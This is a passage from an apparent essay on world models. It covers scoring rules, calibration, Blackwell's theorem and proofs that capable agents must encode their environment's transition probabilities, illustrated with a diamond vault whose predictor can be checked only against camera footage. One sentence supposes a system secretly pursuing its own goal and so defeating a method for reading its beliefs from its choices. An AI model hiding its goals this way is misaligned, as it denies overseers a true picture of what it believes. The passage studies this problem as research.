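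The reverse construction may look like a trick, since few people have the goal of getting a good mark. But one can also build the familiar scores out of ordinary goals like the dealer's. Compare her with a dealer who always knows whether the stone is real. If the stone is glass, she loses t by buying it, which she does at every price below p. If the stone is real, she misses a gain of 1 − t by refusing it, which she does at every price of p or more. Averaged over all prices from 0 to 1 with equal weight, her shortfall is

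∫₀ᵖ t dt = p²/2 for a glass stone, and ∫ₚ¹ (1 − t) dt = (1 − p)²/2 for a real one.

Doubling these gives the Brier score. So the Brier score is an average over dealers who face different prices, even though it looks like a measure of accuracy unrelated to anyone's goals. If we instead give each price the weight 1/(t(1 − t)), the same calculation gives −ln(1 − p) for a glass stone and −ln p for a real one. This is the logarithmic score, which engineers commonly use to train language models. It puts far more weight than the Brier score on prices near 0 and 1, where a user needs to tell a small risk from a tiny one.

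The statistician Mark Schervish gave a general representation of this kind in 1989. *U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) proves a version for bounded scores of yes-or-no forecasts. Each such score is a weighted sum of threshold goals, plus a linear term that doesn't affect comparisons between forecasters on the same events. It also shows that, for four or more outcomes, no family of scores with finitely many parameters can generate all the rest, as the single threshold t does for two. A world model usually forecasts far more than four outcomes, so anyone who scores it is weighting a set of goals that would be hard to list.

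An instrumentalist can argue that if every accuracy score is a weighting of goals, then choosing a score means choosing whose needs count, even when the stated aim is accuracy for its own sake. A realist can answer that the true probability is the unique best forecast under any weighting that gives some weight to every range of prices. The weights affect only how the score ranks forecasts that are wrong or incomplete.

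### The true distribution is best for every goal

The realist's answer depends on a short theorem that holds for any number of outcomes. Let d be the true distribution over states of the world and c any other distribution. An agent who believes d takes the action a*(d), and an agent who believes c takes a*(c). Their expected payoffs, computed with the true probabilities, satisfy

Σ d(s) u(a*(d), s) ≥ Σ d(s) u(a*(c), s),

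because a*(d) is by definition the action that makes the sum Σ d(s) u(a, s) as large as possible. Nothing in the proof depends on what u is, so the true distribution is at least as good as any other for every decision problem.

It is also the only distribution with this property. Suppose a forecaster says q about an event whose true probability is p. A dealer who relies on the forecast and whose price lies between p and q will buy when she should refuse, or refuse when she should buy. On average, she loses the difference between p and her price. This is why the model that exaggerated the chance of a thief did harm only when the owner's threshold for locking the vault lay between the true probability and the model's.

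The theorem concerns the distribution over everything that affects the payoff, so Harry, whose correct belief about a timetable would put him on a plane that is going to crash, is not a counterexample. His payoff also depends on the crash, and he was badly wrong about the chance of arriving.

The proof assumes that beliefs affect the payoff only through actions, so it doesn't cover a patient whose optimism speeds her recovery whether or not it is justified. It also leaves out the difficulty of finding the true distribution, which may be far too complicated for any machine to store. This second limit applies to every world model. Knowing that a perfect model would outperform two imperfect ones doesn't help an engineer choose between them.

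### Two honest forecasters

Even models that contain no false statements can be imperfect in this sense. Suppose half the stones on the market are diamonds and the other half are glass. Forecaster A has a test that detects half of the glass stones and never rejects a diamond. Out of every twelve stones, he gives three a probability of 0 of being diamonds, and all three are glass. He gives the other nine a probability of 2/3, and six of them are diamonds. Forecaster B has a test that confirms half of the diamonds and never passes a glass stone. She gives three stones a probability of 1, and all three are diamonds. She gives the other nine a probability of 1/3, and three of them are diamonds.

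Both forecasters are perfectly *calibrated*, meaning their stated probabilities match the frequencies. For example, two thirds of the stones that A puts at 2/3 are real. The dealer's average profit per stone is the average of max(p − t, 0), because she buys only when p exceeds the price t.

At a price of 0.2, a dealer who relies on A buys nine stones for 1.8 and gets six diamonds, a profit of 4.2, or 0.35 for each of the twelve stones on offer. A dealer who relies on B buys all twelve, because even B's lowest forecast, 1/3, is above 0.2. She pays 2.4 for the same six diamonds and makes 0.30 per stone. A is more profitable when stones are cheap because it lets the dealer avoid three that aren't diamonds.

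When stones are expensive, a customer profits from knowing which ones are certain to be diamonds. At a price of 0.8, A's customer never buys and makes nothing, because 2/3 is below the price. B's customer buys the three certain diamonds for 2.4 and makes 0.6, or 0.05 per stone.

The table also includes a forecaster who has both tests. Of twelve stones, she knows that three are glass and three are real, and she gives each of the other six a 1/2 chance of being real.

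| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B | Both tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit per stone at price 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Profit per stone at price 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Profit per stone at price 0.8 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/8 |

The Brier score ranks A and B equal because it weights all prices equally, and A loses at high prices what he gains at low ones. A score with more weight on low prices would rank A higher. Neither ranking corrects an error in the other, because A and B never contradict each other about a stone that either of them is sure of.

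Even two standard scores can rank a pair like this in opposite orders. In an example from Foster and Hart, a cautious forecaster gives five events a probability of 1/5 and five others 4/5. A bolder one gives a probability of 0 twice, 1 twice and 1/2 six times. Both are perfectly calibrated. The bolder forecaster has the better Brier score, 0.15 against 0.16, where lower is better (Foster and Hart use a version that doubles both numbers). The cautious one does better on the spherical score, another common proper rule, with 0.1754 against 0.1757, where lower is again better. The differences are small, but they show that "more accurate" has no single meaning for a pair of incomplete forecasters.

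### When every goal gives the same ranking

If someone sometimes misread the result of A's test, every customer would do at least as well with the original result. The mathematician David Blackwell found in the early 1950s that one forecaster is at least as good as another for every goal only in cases of this kind. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (Liang, 2022) gives Blackwell's theorem and its proof for finite sets of states.

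The theorem is about *signals*. A signal gives each message s some probability σ(s | θ) when the state of the world is θ. A second signal σ′ is a *garbling* of σ if one can produce its messages from those of σ by a random procedure that never looks at the state. In symbols, there are probabilities γ(s′ | s) such that

σ′(s′ | θ) = Σₛ γ(s′ | s) σ(s | θ), for every s′ and θ.

Blackwell proved that σ′ is a garbling of σ if and only if σ is at least as valuable as σ′ in every decision problem and for every set of starting probabilities. If σ′ is a garbling of σ, an agent who has σ can apply the random procedure that turns σ into σ′ and then act as she would on σ′, so she can never do worse. More surprisingly, if no such procedure exists, σ′ is worth more than σ in some decision problem.

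In one of Liang's examples, there are two equally likely states, and a test names the correct one three times in four. Running the test twice is at least as good as running it once for every goal, because anyone can ignore the second result. But someone who only wants to guess the state gains nothing from the second run. She is still right three quarters of the time, because a conflicting second result only makes the two states equally likely again. The second run helps a dealer deciding whether to pay 0.8 for a stone that is worth 1 in one state and nothing in the other. One favourable result raises the probability that the stone is valuable to 0.75, which isn't enough to justify buying it, but two raise it to 0.9. Comparing tests on a single goal can therefore miss a difference in information that comparing them on all goals would reveal.

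The order is partial because most pairs of signals fail the garbling test in both directions. Forecasters A and B are such a pair. No random procedure can turn A's reports into B's, because B sometimes gives a message that only real diamonds can produce. Both of A's messages can come from glass, so any message generated from them can too. By the same reasoning, no random procedure can turn B's reports into A's, because A sometimes gives a message that only glass can produce.

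Blackwell's theorem is useful in the dispute between the two criteria because garbling depends only on how messages relate to the state, not on anyone's goals. Whenever a realist can say that one signal contains more information than another, an instrumentalist can say that everyone would prefer it, and vice versa. They differ over pairs like A and B, which the realist cannot rank and the instrumentalist ranks differently depending on the goal.

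Feng, Qian and Tang (2025), in *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?*, define the *informativeness gap* from one predictor to another as the largest advantage that the first gives its users over users of the second in any decision problem, with payoffs scaled so that the outcome changes the payoff of any action by at most 1. For two calibrated predictors of the same event, the gap is twice the largest amount, at any price, by which the dealer's profit with the first exceeds the profit with the second. A's largest lead over B is 1/12, at a price of 1/3, and B's largest lead over A is also 1/12, at a price of 2/3, so the gap is 1/6 in each direction. If the gap from A to B were zero, B would be at least as good as A for every goal.

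Calibrated predictors also form a lattice, in which any two have a least informative predictor that is at least as good as both. For A and B, this is the forecaster with both tests. At every price, her customers make exactly as much as the better of A's and B's customers, as the table shows for three prices. So when two incomplete models are each better for some purposes, there may be a third that everyone would prefer to either, and looking for it doesn't require deciding whose purposes matter more.

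The ranking also depends on what people want to learn. Rosenthal (2025), in *Prior-Free Blackwell*, considers a decision maker who sees how often each message occurs overall and wants to know how often each state occurs. By that standard, A and B are equally good. A rejects half of all fakes and B confirms half of all diamonds, so a museum could use either one to work out exactly what share of a very large collection was real.

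### Trusting a forecaster who doesn't know your goal

People who build a world model rarely know everything its users will want. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore ask what a forecaster can guarantee to an agent whose goals are unknown. They measure the agent's *regret*, which is how much more she would have earned by ignoring the forecaster and assuming the base rate every time.

A good Brier score does not rule out regret. In the paper's example, half of a long series of events happen. The forecaster always claims to be certain and is right 80% of the time. His Brier score is 0.20, better than the 0.25 of someone who always says 50%. The agent must bet on every event. A bet that it will happen wins 0.9 or loses 0.1, and a bet that it won't happen wins 0.1 or loses 0.9. If she always assumes 50%, she bets that every event will happen and earns 0.4 per round. If she trusts the forecaster,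 she earns only 0.3, because when he wrongly says that an event is impossible, she bets against it and loses 0.9.

Choosing a different score would not solve the problem, because no single score can guarantee that forecasts are useful to everyone. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that for every bounded proper score there is another, and a series of forecasts that does essentially as well as the base rate on the first but much worse on the second.

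Good calibration limits an agent's regret. Kleinberg and colleagues show that if an agent's payoffs lie between −1 and 1, her total regret is at most four times the forecaster's total calibration error. That error is the sum, over all the probabilities the forecaster has used, of the difference between the number of times the event happened and the number of times it should have. The overconfident forecaster is poorly calibrated, since events that he called certain happened only 80% of the time.

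This guarantee does not require perfect calibration, however. Suppose it rains on half of all days, and a forecaster says slightly more than 50% before each rainy day and slightly less before each dry one, never using the same number twice. His calibration error is enormous because he uses each number only once, and it is far from the outcome. Yet nobody would do worse by trusting him than by assuming 50%, since every adjustment is in the right direction. Kleinberg and colleagues define the *U-calibration* error as the largest regret that any agent with bounded payoffs could have from trusting the forecasts. They give a forecasting method that keeps this error on the order of √T over T rounds, whatever the outcomes. No method can guarantee such a low calibration error.

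The direction of the small adjustments matters. Hartline and colleagues describe a forecaster who gives a 50.01% chance of rain on dry days and a 49.99% chance on rainy ones. Measured by distance, his forecasts are within 0.01 percentage points of perfect calibration, because saying 50% every day would be perfectly calibrated. But someone who carries an umbrella whenever the forecast is above 50% will carry one on every dry day and leave it at home on every rainy one.

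A user who noticed this could reverse the forecasts and always be right. The forecasts are perfectly informative but mislabelled, like the lamp that lights only when the diamond is missing. Foster and Hart use a stricter definition of regret that counts this missed opportunity. They compare what a user earns by trusting the forecasts with what she could have earned by using the best of all rules for turning forecasts into actions, including rules that reverse them.

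With this definition, they prove that calibration is equivalent to having no regret for every bounded payoff function. Let f be how often the event happened on the occasions when the forecaster said c. The best fixed action for those occasions is a*(f), but a user who trusts the forecast takes a*(c). If c equals f, she has no regret. If they differ, there is a dealer whose price lies between them, and with that dealer she regrets her choice. When the difference is small, the regret of anyone with bounded payoffs is also small, so as forecasts approach calibration, regret shrinks for all such users at once.

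Calibration is the nearest thing in the theory of forecasts to a standard of correctness that serves every goal, and it is defined by agreement with frequencies in the world. But it is a weak standard, because it requires no knowledge of the subject. Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster who randomizes can guarantee calibration in the long run whatever the outcomes are. Someone who says 1/2 about every stone is as well calibrated as A or B.

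The forecasters differ in *refinement*, which is added to the calibration error to give the Brier score. The refinement term is lower when the forecaster sorts events into groups with more uniform outcomes. The person who always says 1/2 has a refinement score of 1/4, whereas A and B each have 1/6. If the calibration error vanishes under the Brier score, it vanishes under every bounded proper score. But a ranking by refinement can change with the scoring rule, which is why Foster and Hart's cautious and bold forecasters could swap ranks.

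A slightly miscalibrated forecaster can therefore be better for everyone than a calibrated one. Feng and colleagues compare a calibrated forecaster who says 50% every day with a miscalibrated one who says 0% or 100% on 99 days out of 100 and is always right on those days. On the remaining days, the miscalibrated forecaster says 49% when the true frequency is 51%, or the reverse. Every decision maker does at least as well with the miscalibrated forecaster.

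Foster and Hart also describe a stronger standard, *complete calibeating*, which takes account of what another forecaster knows. B is calibrated on all the stones to which she gives 1/3, but none of those that A has rejected are real, so B would do better to listen to A. A forecaster completely calibeats A if her probabilities remain calibrated when the stones are also grouped by A's forecasts. Foster and Hart prove that this is equivalent to her users having no regret and gaining nothing by also consulting A, for all bounded payoffs. The forecaster with both tests satisfies both conditions with respect to A and B. The standard doesn't depend on a particular goal, but it does depend on which rivals the forecaster is compared with. A forecaster who knows everything A and B know may still miss something that neither of them has noticed.

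Trying to serve every goal can also conflict with honesty. *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (Qiao and Zhao, 2025) shows that a forecaster who knows the true probabilities can sometimes get a much lower U-calibration error by misreporting them. At worst, the truthful forecaster's error grows in proportion to the number of rounds, while a strategic forecaster's grows only in proportion to the square root of that number. This is consistent with the theorem that truth is best for every decision problem, because that theorem fixes the goal first and then averages over outcomes. U-calibration error is instead the regret for whichever goal has the most regret once the outcomes are known, and a forecaster can sometimes reduce that maximum by hedging.

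Qiao and Zhao prove that some conflict of this kind is unavoidable, because no measure can accept correct forecasts, limit the regret of every user and reward truthfulness in all circumstances. The conflict mostly disappears if small random disturbances affect the probabilities of the events, and for that case they construct a measure that comes close to meeting all three demands. Real events are usually subject to such disturbances, so the conflict is probably less serious in practice. The result still shows that ensuring no user regrets trusting a forecaster is a different requirement from ensuring that she says what she believes, even when she is only forecasting rain.

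### What the no-free-lunch theorem averages over

People sometimes cite the no-free-lunch theorem to argue that one model can be better than another only for some purpose. David Wolpert published the version for learning in 1996. In this version, a "world" assigns one of k possible labels to each input in a finite set. A learner sees the correct labels of some inputs and guesses the rest. The average accuracy of those guesses, with all possible worlds weighted equally, is 1/k for every learner.

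For example, suppose a box contains three stones, each either real or glass, so there are eight possible worlds. An inspector examines two stones and finds that both are real. Two worlds fit what he has seen, one where the third stone is real and one where it is glass. Whether he guesses that the third stone resembles the others or differs from them, he is right in exactly one of those two worlds. The same is true whatever he finds in the first two stones.

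The no-free-lunch theorem averages over worlds and keeps one goal, which is to guess as many labels as possible. The theorem about true distributions fixes the world and varies the goal, and it finds that the true distribution is best for every goal. So the no-free-lunch theorem is about how to learn when one has no idea which world one is in, and it doesn't support the idea that the best model of our world depends on what one wants.

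The most common reply to the theorem is that its equal weighting is a strong assumption. If all assignments of labels are equally likely, each unseen label is an independent random draw, so past observations are no evidence about it, and neither people nor machines could learn from experience. In a world with regularities, learners that look for the right regularities do better than those that don't. A defender of the theorem can ask what justifies expecting regularities, since past success supports that expectation only if the future resembles the past. This is the problem of induction, and it applies equally to truth and usefulness, because a model valued only for its usefulness must also keep being useful.

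A result in which goals do play the part of worlds is possible when memory is limited. Let X be whether a stone is real and Y whether the vault is locked, and treat the two as independent fair coin flips. A model has room for one bit, and its user will face one of three tasks: to guess X, to guess Y, or to guess their XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of X and Y is true. If the model stores X, the user is always right about X and right half the time about each of the others. Storing Y or the XOR gives the same three scores in a different order:

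| Stored bit | Guess X | Guess Y | Guess XOR | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Y | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| XOR | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 2/3 |

All three models are entirely true, and each contains one bit of information. Neither accuracy nor an average over the goals distinguishes them, so choosing between them requires deciding which task matters more.

Some ways of using the bit are better on average than others. Suppose the model stores whether X and Y are *both* true. A quarter of the time the answer is yes, and the user then knows both X and Y. When the answer is no, three equally likely cases remain, and on each of the three tasks her best guess is right in two of those cases. Her accuracy is 1/4 + 3/4 × 2/3 = 3/4 on every task, which is higher than the other models' average of 2/3, although this model contains less information, about 0.81 bits. Someone with no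 idea which task is coming should prefer it, but someone who expects to need X more than half the time should store X.

A machine with limited memory therefore has to choose what to represent. A realist can accept that goals should guide this choice, because leaving something out does not count as an error under the realist criterion.

### Goals that concern only images

All these comparisons require that someone eventually finds out what happened. Dealers learn whether their stones are real, and everyone can see whether it rained. But the SmartVault's designers can check the predictor's forecasts only against the camera's images, so they can score only goals about images.

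Suppose two world models assign the same probability to every image, after every history h and action a:

P₁(y | h, a) = P₂(y | h, a).

The first model represents the object on the pedestal as a diamond, and the second represents it as a glass copy. If a plan chooses each action based on the history so far, the probability that it leads to a particular sequence of images is the product of the probabilities of each image given what came before. Every factor is the same under both models, so the product is too. Any payoff that depends only on actions and images therefore has the same expected value under both models, for every such plan.

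The two models therefore recommend the same plans for every goal about images, so no weighting of those goals can distinguish them. Their image forecasts also get the same Brier score, logarithmic score, calibration error and U-calibration error.

If an owner's goal concerns the diamond itself, the theorem that truth is best for every decision problem covers her case, since a "state" in that theorem can include the diamond. She therefore has a reason to want a model that is right about the diamond, but the theorem doesn't give the designers a way to select such a model by scoring forecasts of footage.

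Rosenthal's analysis shows why more footage would not help. Let the possible states be a diamond, a glass copy and an empty pedestal. The camera shows a stone in the first two states and a bare pedestal in the third:

| | Diamond | Glass copy | Empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image of a stone | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Image of a bare pedestal | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Moving some probability from "diamond" to "glass copy" leaves the probabilities of the two images unchanged. The change (1, −1, 0) therefore lies in the *null space* of the table, the set of changes to the state probabilities that have no effect on the signal probabilities. Rosenthal assumes that the decision maker knows the frequencies of all the signals exactly, as if she had watched forever, but she still cannot rule out any distribution that differs from the true one by such a change. A heat probe that reacts differently to diamond and glass would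 add rows to the table and remove this null space. An extra camera with the same view would leave the null space unchanged because it would only repeat existing rows.

What the owner does then depends on what she believed before seeing the images. Suppose a real diamond is worth 1,000, a glass copy is worth 1, and a trader offers her 50 for whatever is on the pedestal. Rosenthal's decision maker judges each action by the worst case that fits the data. If she knows nothing else, she has to allow for a 100% probability that the stone is glass, so she sells. Another owner who was already 99% sure that the stone was real would keep it. Watching the camera all night would leave her 99% sure, because every image would be equally likely with a diamond or a copy.

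## Theorems on what success at many goals implies about an agent's model

We can score a forecaster's stated probabilities against what happens, but an agent that only acts states none, and it may not have a world model at all. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour doesn't require one, because a machine can keep sensing the world and reacting to it instead of consulting a model. Engineers have since trained agents that handle many tasks without an explicit model. If these agents had no implicit model either, a system could be useful for almost anything without representing the world, and the realist criterion would not apply to it.

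Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that this cannot happen in a simple kind of environment if the agent succeeds at enough goals. They use only the agent's choices to calculate how its surroundings respond to its actions. In Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's older "good regulator theorem" (1970), anything that controls a system well must be a model of it, but as Richens and colleagues point out, "model" there includes any deterministic rule for choosing actions, even one that picks the same action in every state.

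### Agents, goals and failure rates

The environment in the theorem has finitely many states and fixed transition probabilities. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of moving from state s to state s′ after action a, and a world model here is a table of approximate values for these probabilities. The agent has at least two actions and always sees the current state. From any state, the agent can reach any other through some sequence of actions, which excludes irreversible events such as a theft after which nobody can recover the diamond.

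A simple goal is to reach certain states or take certain actions now, at the next step or eventually. Simple goals can be combined into a sequence, and a larger goal may let the agent choose between sequences. A maintenance robot, for example, might have to either carry out the steps of a repair in order or find an engineer and report the fault. The *depth* of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence.

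The agent is a *policy*, a rule that takes the history so far and a goal and returns an action. It has a failure rate of at most δ on goals up to depth n if, for every such goal,

P(agent succeeds) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(best possible policy succeeds).

If the best policy would achieve a goal 80% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 must achieve it at least 72% of the time. The definition requires only competence and makes no assumptions about how the agent was trained, what is inside it or whether its preferences are rational.

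### Reading probabilities from choices

Suppose an agent uses a robot arm to push an open vault door, and each push latches the door with probability p. To find p from the agent's choices, we give it an either-or goal. It must ring a bell or sound a horn, then push the door ten times, reopening it whenever it latches. The agent succeeds if it rang the bell and the door latches at most k times, or if it sounded the horn and the door latches more than k times.

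The best policy starts with the signal for the more likely result. If p is 0.7, the chance of at most six latches in ten pushes is 0.35, and the chance of at most seven is 0.62. The best agent therefore sounds the horn when k is 6 and rings the bell when k is 7. Dividing 7, the k at which it switches, by the 10 pushes gives 0.7, which is p. We need to see only the agent's first action, so we can test every k without moving the door. Repeating this for every state, action and outcome recovers the whole table.

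The threshold k works like the price in the stone dealer's problem, where her purchases at many prices would reveal the probability she relied on. An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late. With δ = 0.5, it could switch at 6, 7 or 8, so the estimate could be anything from 0.6 to 0.8. In general, if p̂ is the estimate, Richens and colleagues prove that

|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

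Here n is the depth of the goal. Ten pushes give a depth of 21, since each push adds two subgoals and the signal adds one. The bound is loosest when p is 1/2. At that value, an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 on goals up to depth 51 has a bound of √(0.5/(50 × 0.9)), or about 0.105. An agent with a failure rate of 0.5 on goals up to depth 501 has a bound of √(0.5/(500 × 0.5)), or about 0.045. The second agent may fail far more often, but its choices reveal more because longer goals require finer distinctions.

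Rare events are an exception. If p is 0.01, the bound for the first agent is 0.021, about twice the probability. 25 pushes would probably produce no latches, so even a perfect agent would ring the bell at k = 0, and the estimate would be zero. An agent can be competent at fairly long goals without having learned that a 1% danger exists.

Richens and colleagues tried a simpler version of the method on agents in an artificial world with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents had learned from between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behaviour. With questions of depth 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 for the agents with the least experience to 0.034 for those with the most. The method worked even though all the agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption. But these agents planned with explicit models they had learned, so the experiment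 shows that the questions can recover a model already known to exist. It is weaker evidence about agents built without one.

### Agents that look one step ahead

An agent whose goals all concern the next state doesn't need a table of transition probabilities. To latch the door at the next step, it needs to know only whether pushing or pulling is more likely to work. It will push if pushing works 90% of the time and pulling 80%, and also if the chances are 2% and 1%. Richens and colleagues prove that a policy can be optimal for every goal of this kind and still place no limit on any single transition probability. Their proof uses environments in which all actions have the same effects, so every choice is optimal and the transition probabilities can't be inferred from the agent's choices.

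Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, gives a reason to think that short-term choices, and not only long-term planning, can require accurate probabilities. He lets an agent choose between betting on an event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. As the lottery's odds vary, the agent's choices reveal the probability of the event, even if the event is only one step away. A single bet at even odds reveals only whether the probability is above or below 1/2. So a wide enough range of alternatives to compare forces an agent to have accurate probabilities, and repeated pushes are one way to provide that range.

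### Accuracy and broad usefulness

The theorem strengthens the realist's reply to the pragmatist who recommends caring only about success. We already know that the true distribution is at least as good as any other for every decision problem. The theorem adds a near converse: an agent that succeeds at enough goals must make choices that reflect the true probabilities, even if it values only success.

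The theorem defines success in terms of the true transition probabilities. An agent's failure rate depends on how often it would achieve its goals, and that depends on how often the door really latches. The door's behaviour explains why one policy is more successful than another, so the theorem gives no reason to define that behaviour in terms of success. This answers an instrumentalist who argues that if success at a set of goals determines the transition probabilities, calling a model accurate seems to add nothing to calling it useful for those goals.

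The goals are also peculiar, since no owner wants her vault door to latch at most seven times in ten. They test whether an agent knows the probabilities, so it isn't surprising that an agent that does well at them has that knowledge. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, makes the result less dependent on elaborate goals by using goals with only two alternatives, such as getting the door to latch once or having it fail to latch several times in a row. If the probability p that the door latches is 0.3, the chance of three failures in a row is 0.343 and the chance of four is 0.240. An optimal agent therefore prefers three failures to one latch, but one latch to four failures. Those two choices alone imply that p lies between about 0.28 and 0.32.

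Cifuentes also drops the assumption that the agent always makes the same choice in the same situation. Suppose an agent tosses a coin to choose between the bell and the horn, then does its best. It succeeds half the time for every k, which is at least half as often as the best policy, so its failure rate on these goals is at most 0.5. Yet we can learn nothing about the door from its choices. The theorem therefore covers agents that randomize, but only those with a failure rate below 0.5, and the bound is looser. For a depth of 51, a failure rate of 0.1 and p = 1/2, the bound rises from 0.105 to about 0.19.

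### Whether the agent uses the model

A machine could consist of only a huge list that gives an action for every history and goal. The list contains the switching points, so the algorithm recovers the transition probabilities from it, even though the machine does no planning and has no variable for the door. Richens and colleagues accept this limit. They prove that the policy encodes a model, but they don't claim that the agent plans with the model or knows what it contains.

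The list is still a better candidate for a world model than Flint's rock in orbit, whose surface carries traces of human affairs that nobody could interpret. We can interpret the list by looking at the goal, because a machine that sounds the horn will fail unless the door latches more than k times. A machine of realistic size is also unlikely to use such a list. Cifuentes notes that the number of goals of depth n grows doubly exponentially with n, so an agent competent at all of them would probably have to compute its choices from something more compact.

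Richens and colleagues also apply the algorithm under a different assumption, that the agent chooses well by the standard of its own model, whether or not that model is right. The algorithm then recovers what the agent takes the probabilities to be, with the same bound on the error. This is potentially important for honesty, which requires beliefs with definite content. The method also avoids the problem of the owner who leaves her vault unlocked, whose behaviour fits more than one combination of beliefs and goals. The questioner chooses the agent's goal, so only the beliefs remain to be found.

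This works only if the agent adopts the goals it receives. A system secretly pursuing its own goal might choose the bell or the horn for reasons unrelated to the door. Demski's complaint about a "magic goal/belief division" still applies, because the theorem assumes an agent with a separate input for goals. An agent that plans badly may also have a more accurate model than its choices reveal.

### When the range of goals is narrow

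Most machines have far fewer goals than the theorem requires. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) considers an agent with an optimal policy for only one goal. That policy contains n log m bits of information about the environment, where n is now the number of states and m the number of actions. With 20 states and 5 actions, that is about 46 bits, just enough to specify one action in each state. The full table has a separate probability distribution for each of the 100 combinations of state and action.

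An agent that can achieve some goals but not all of them needs a model of part of the world. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, 2026) proves that an agent able to achieve a limited set of intended results must have a predictive model covering the actions that achieve them. An *affordance*, in the paper's terms, is a situation in which an action has its intended result. For example, a robot has an affordance for picking up a block when its hand is next to the block, but not when its hand is across the room.

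In experiments with blocks on a table, Khetarpal and colleagues used a large language model to predict the results of a robot's actions. When they consulted it only about actions likely to have their intended results, the robot had fewer possibilities to search and earned higher rewards than with a full world model. Covering more of the world can therefore make a model less useful if the additional predictions are poor.

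An agent can succeed at a narrow set of goals even when parts of its model are false rather than missing. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) observes that agents often succeed despite a completely wrong model of dynamics irrelevant to their goals. An agent that only operates the vault's locks could be wrong about everything the heating does. The paper therefore proposes identifying which transitions an agent must know for a specific set of goals, then certifying only that it knows those, not that the rest of its model is right.

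### Changes to the environment

An earlier, related theorem varies the environment instead of the goal. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent that keeps performing well under a large set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate *causal* model, one that represents what causes what. If the agent is optimal under all the changes, the model is exact.

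Adapting to changes in an environment requires more knowledge than pursuing many goals in one that stays the same. Suppose a vault's alarm lamp and siren come on at the same moment, and one of them triggers the other. An agent can plan for any goal in the unchanged vault if it knows the transition probabilities, which give how likely each combination of lamp and siren is after each action. But if someone disconnects the siren, the agent needs to know whether the siren was triggering the lamp. Richens and colleagues point out that the transition probabilities are generally not enough to determine this.

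An agent that knows every transition probability exactly may still be unable to say what would have happened if someone had acted differently. Suppose each of two locks fails on half of all nights, and the owner can use only one at a time. The locks might fail on the same nights or on opposite nights. Either way, whichever lock she uses has the same chance of failing, so the same plans are best. After a theft, the owner asks whether the other lock would have held. It would have only if the locks fail on opposite nights. Nayebi proves that, in general, transition probabilities do not determine the answers to such counterfactual questions. An agent's success at every goal in the theorem therefore does not show that it can answer the owner's question, though a locksmith might be able to by examining the locks.

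### When the agent cannot see the state

The theorem assumes that the agent sees the state, but in the SmartVault no sensor reports whether the stone is a diamond. Richens and colleagues left open what an agent would have to learn about hidden variables in such an environment. Cifuentes proves that the theorem still holds there, provided the goals are about the real states.

His proof relies on the fact that an agent can achieve the either-or goals by moving at random after its first action. Given unlimited time, it will reach the right state and take the right action as often as necessary, even if it never knows where it is. Only the first decision requires knowledge, and the agent must know the true probability to make it. An agent whose sensors always gave the same reading would still need to know this probability, and it could achieve its goal without ever finding out that it had done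 so.

The conclusion fails if the goals are about observations instead. In Cifuentes's example, every state of the environment looks the same. All policies then do equally well at such goals, so we can't infer anything about the transition probabilities from the best choices.

The extension therefore helps with hidden variables only if we already know that the agent succeeds at goals about them. An agent that reliably achieved a wide range of goals about real diamonds would need an accurate model of what happens to them. But designers who check only the footage can establish only that the agent succeeds at goals about footage.

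Nayebi works out what success at goals about observations requires. In his setting, a test specifies a series of actions and a result the sensors could report, and the agent bets on whether that result will occur. He measures the agent's average shortfall from the best possible success rate, which can be small even if the agent fails badly at a few tests. If the average shortfall is small, the agent must bet correctly on most results whose probabilities are well away from 1/2, and must remember the past observations those bets depend on.

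For example, suppose the camera shows a closed door in two cases, but in one of them earlier footage showed a thief cutting the alarm wire. The agent must bet on whether the alarm lamp will light when the door is opened. The chance that it lights is 90% if the wire is intact and 10% if it is cut. An agent whose memory treats the two cases alike must bet the same way in both. In one of them it succeeds 10% of the time when 90% was possible, a relative shortfall of 89%, so its average shortfall over the two cases is 44%. An agent with a smaller average shortfall must have a memory that distinguishes the two cases.

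These results support predictive adequacy more than the realist criterion. Nayebi notes that different hidden dynamics can produce the same observable behaviour, so low regret doesn't identify the true ones. He also proves that if two agents do almost perfectly on the same tests, and neither remembers more than the tests require, their memories will match except for labelling. He connects this to the hypothesis that capable systems converge on a shared model of reality, but in his theorem the tests determine what they converge on. If the camera films a thief swapping the diamond for a perfect copy, and the swap makes no difference to any later image, two such agents would have matching memories that leave out the swap.

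## Experiments that separate usefulness from accuracy

A theorem shows that an agent that succeeds at enough goals must have an accurate model of how its surroundings respond to its actions. The theorem doesn't cover agents with only a few goals, or parts of the world that no goal depends on. Researchers have studied both gaps by breeding simulated foragers, testing robots' world models on tasks missing from the training footage, and looking for maps and laws of physics inside networks trained only to predict sequences.

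The psychologist Donald Hoffman and his colleagues argue that evolution favours useful perception over accurate perception. They compare the senses to a computer's desktop, where a blue icon in the corner of the screen helps someone open a file that is neither blue nor in a corner. On their *interface theory*, what we perceive, including space and time, may resemble the world no more than the icon resembles the file.

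### Foragers that see two colours

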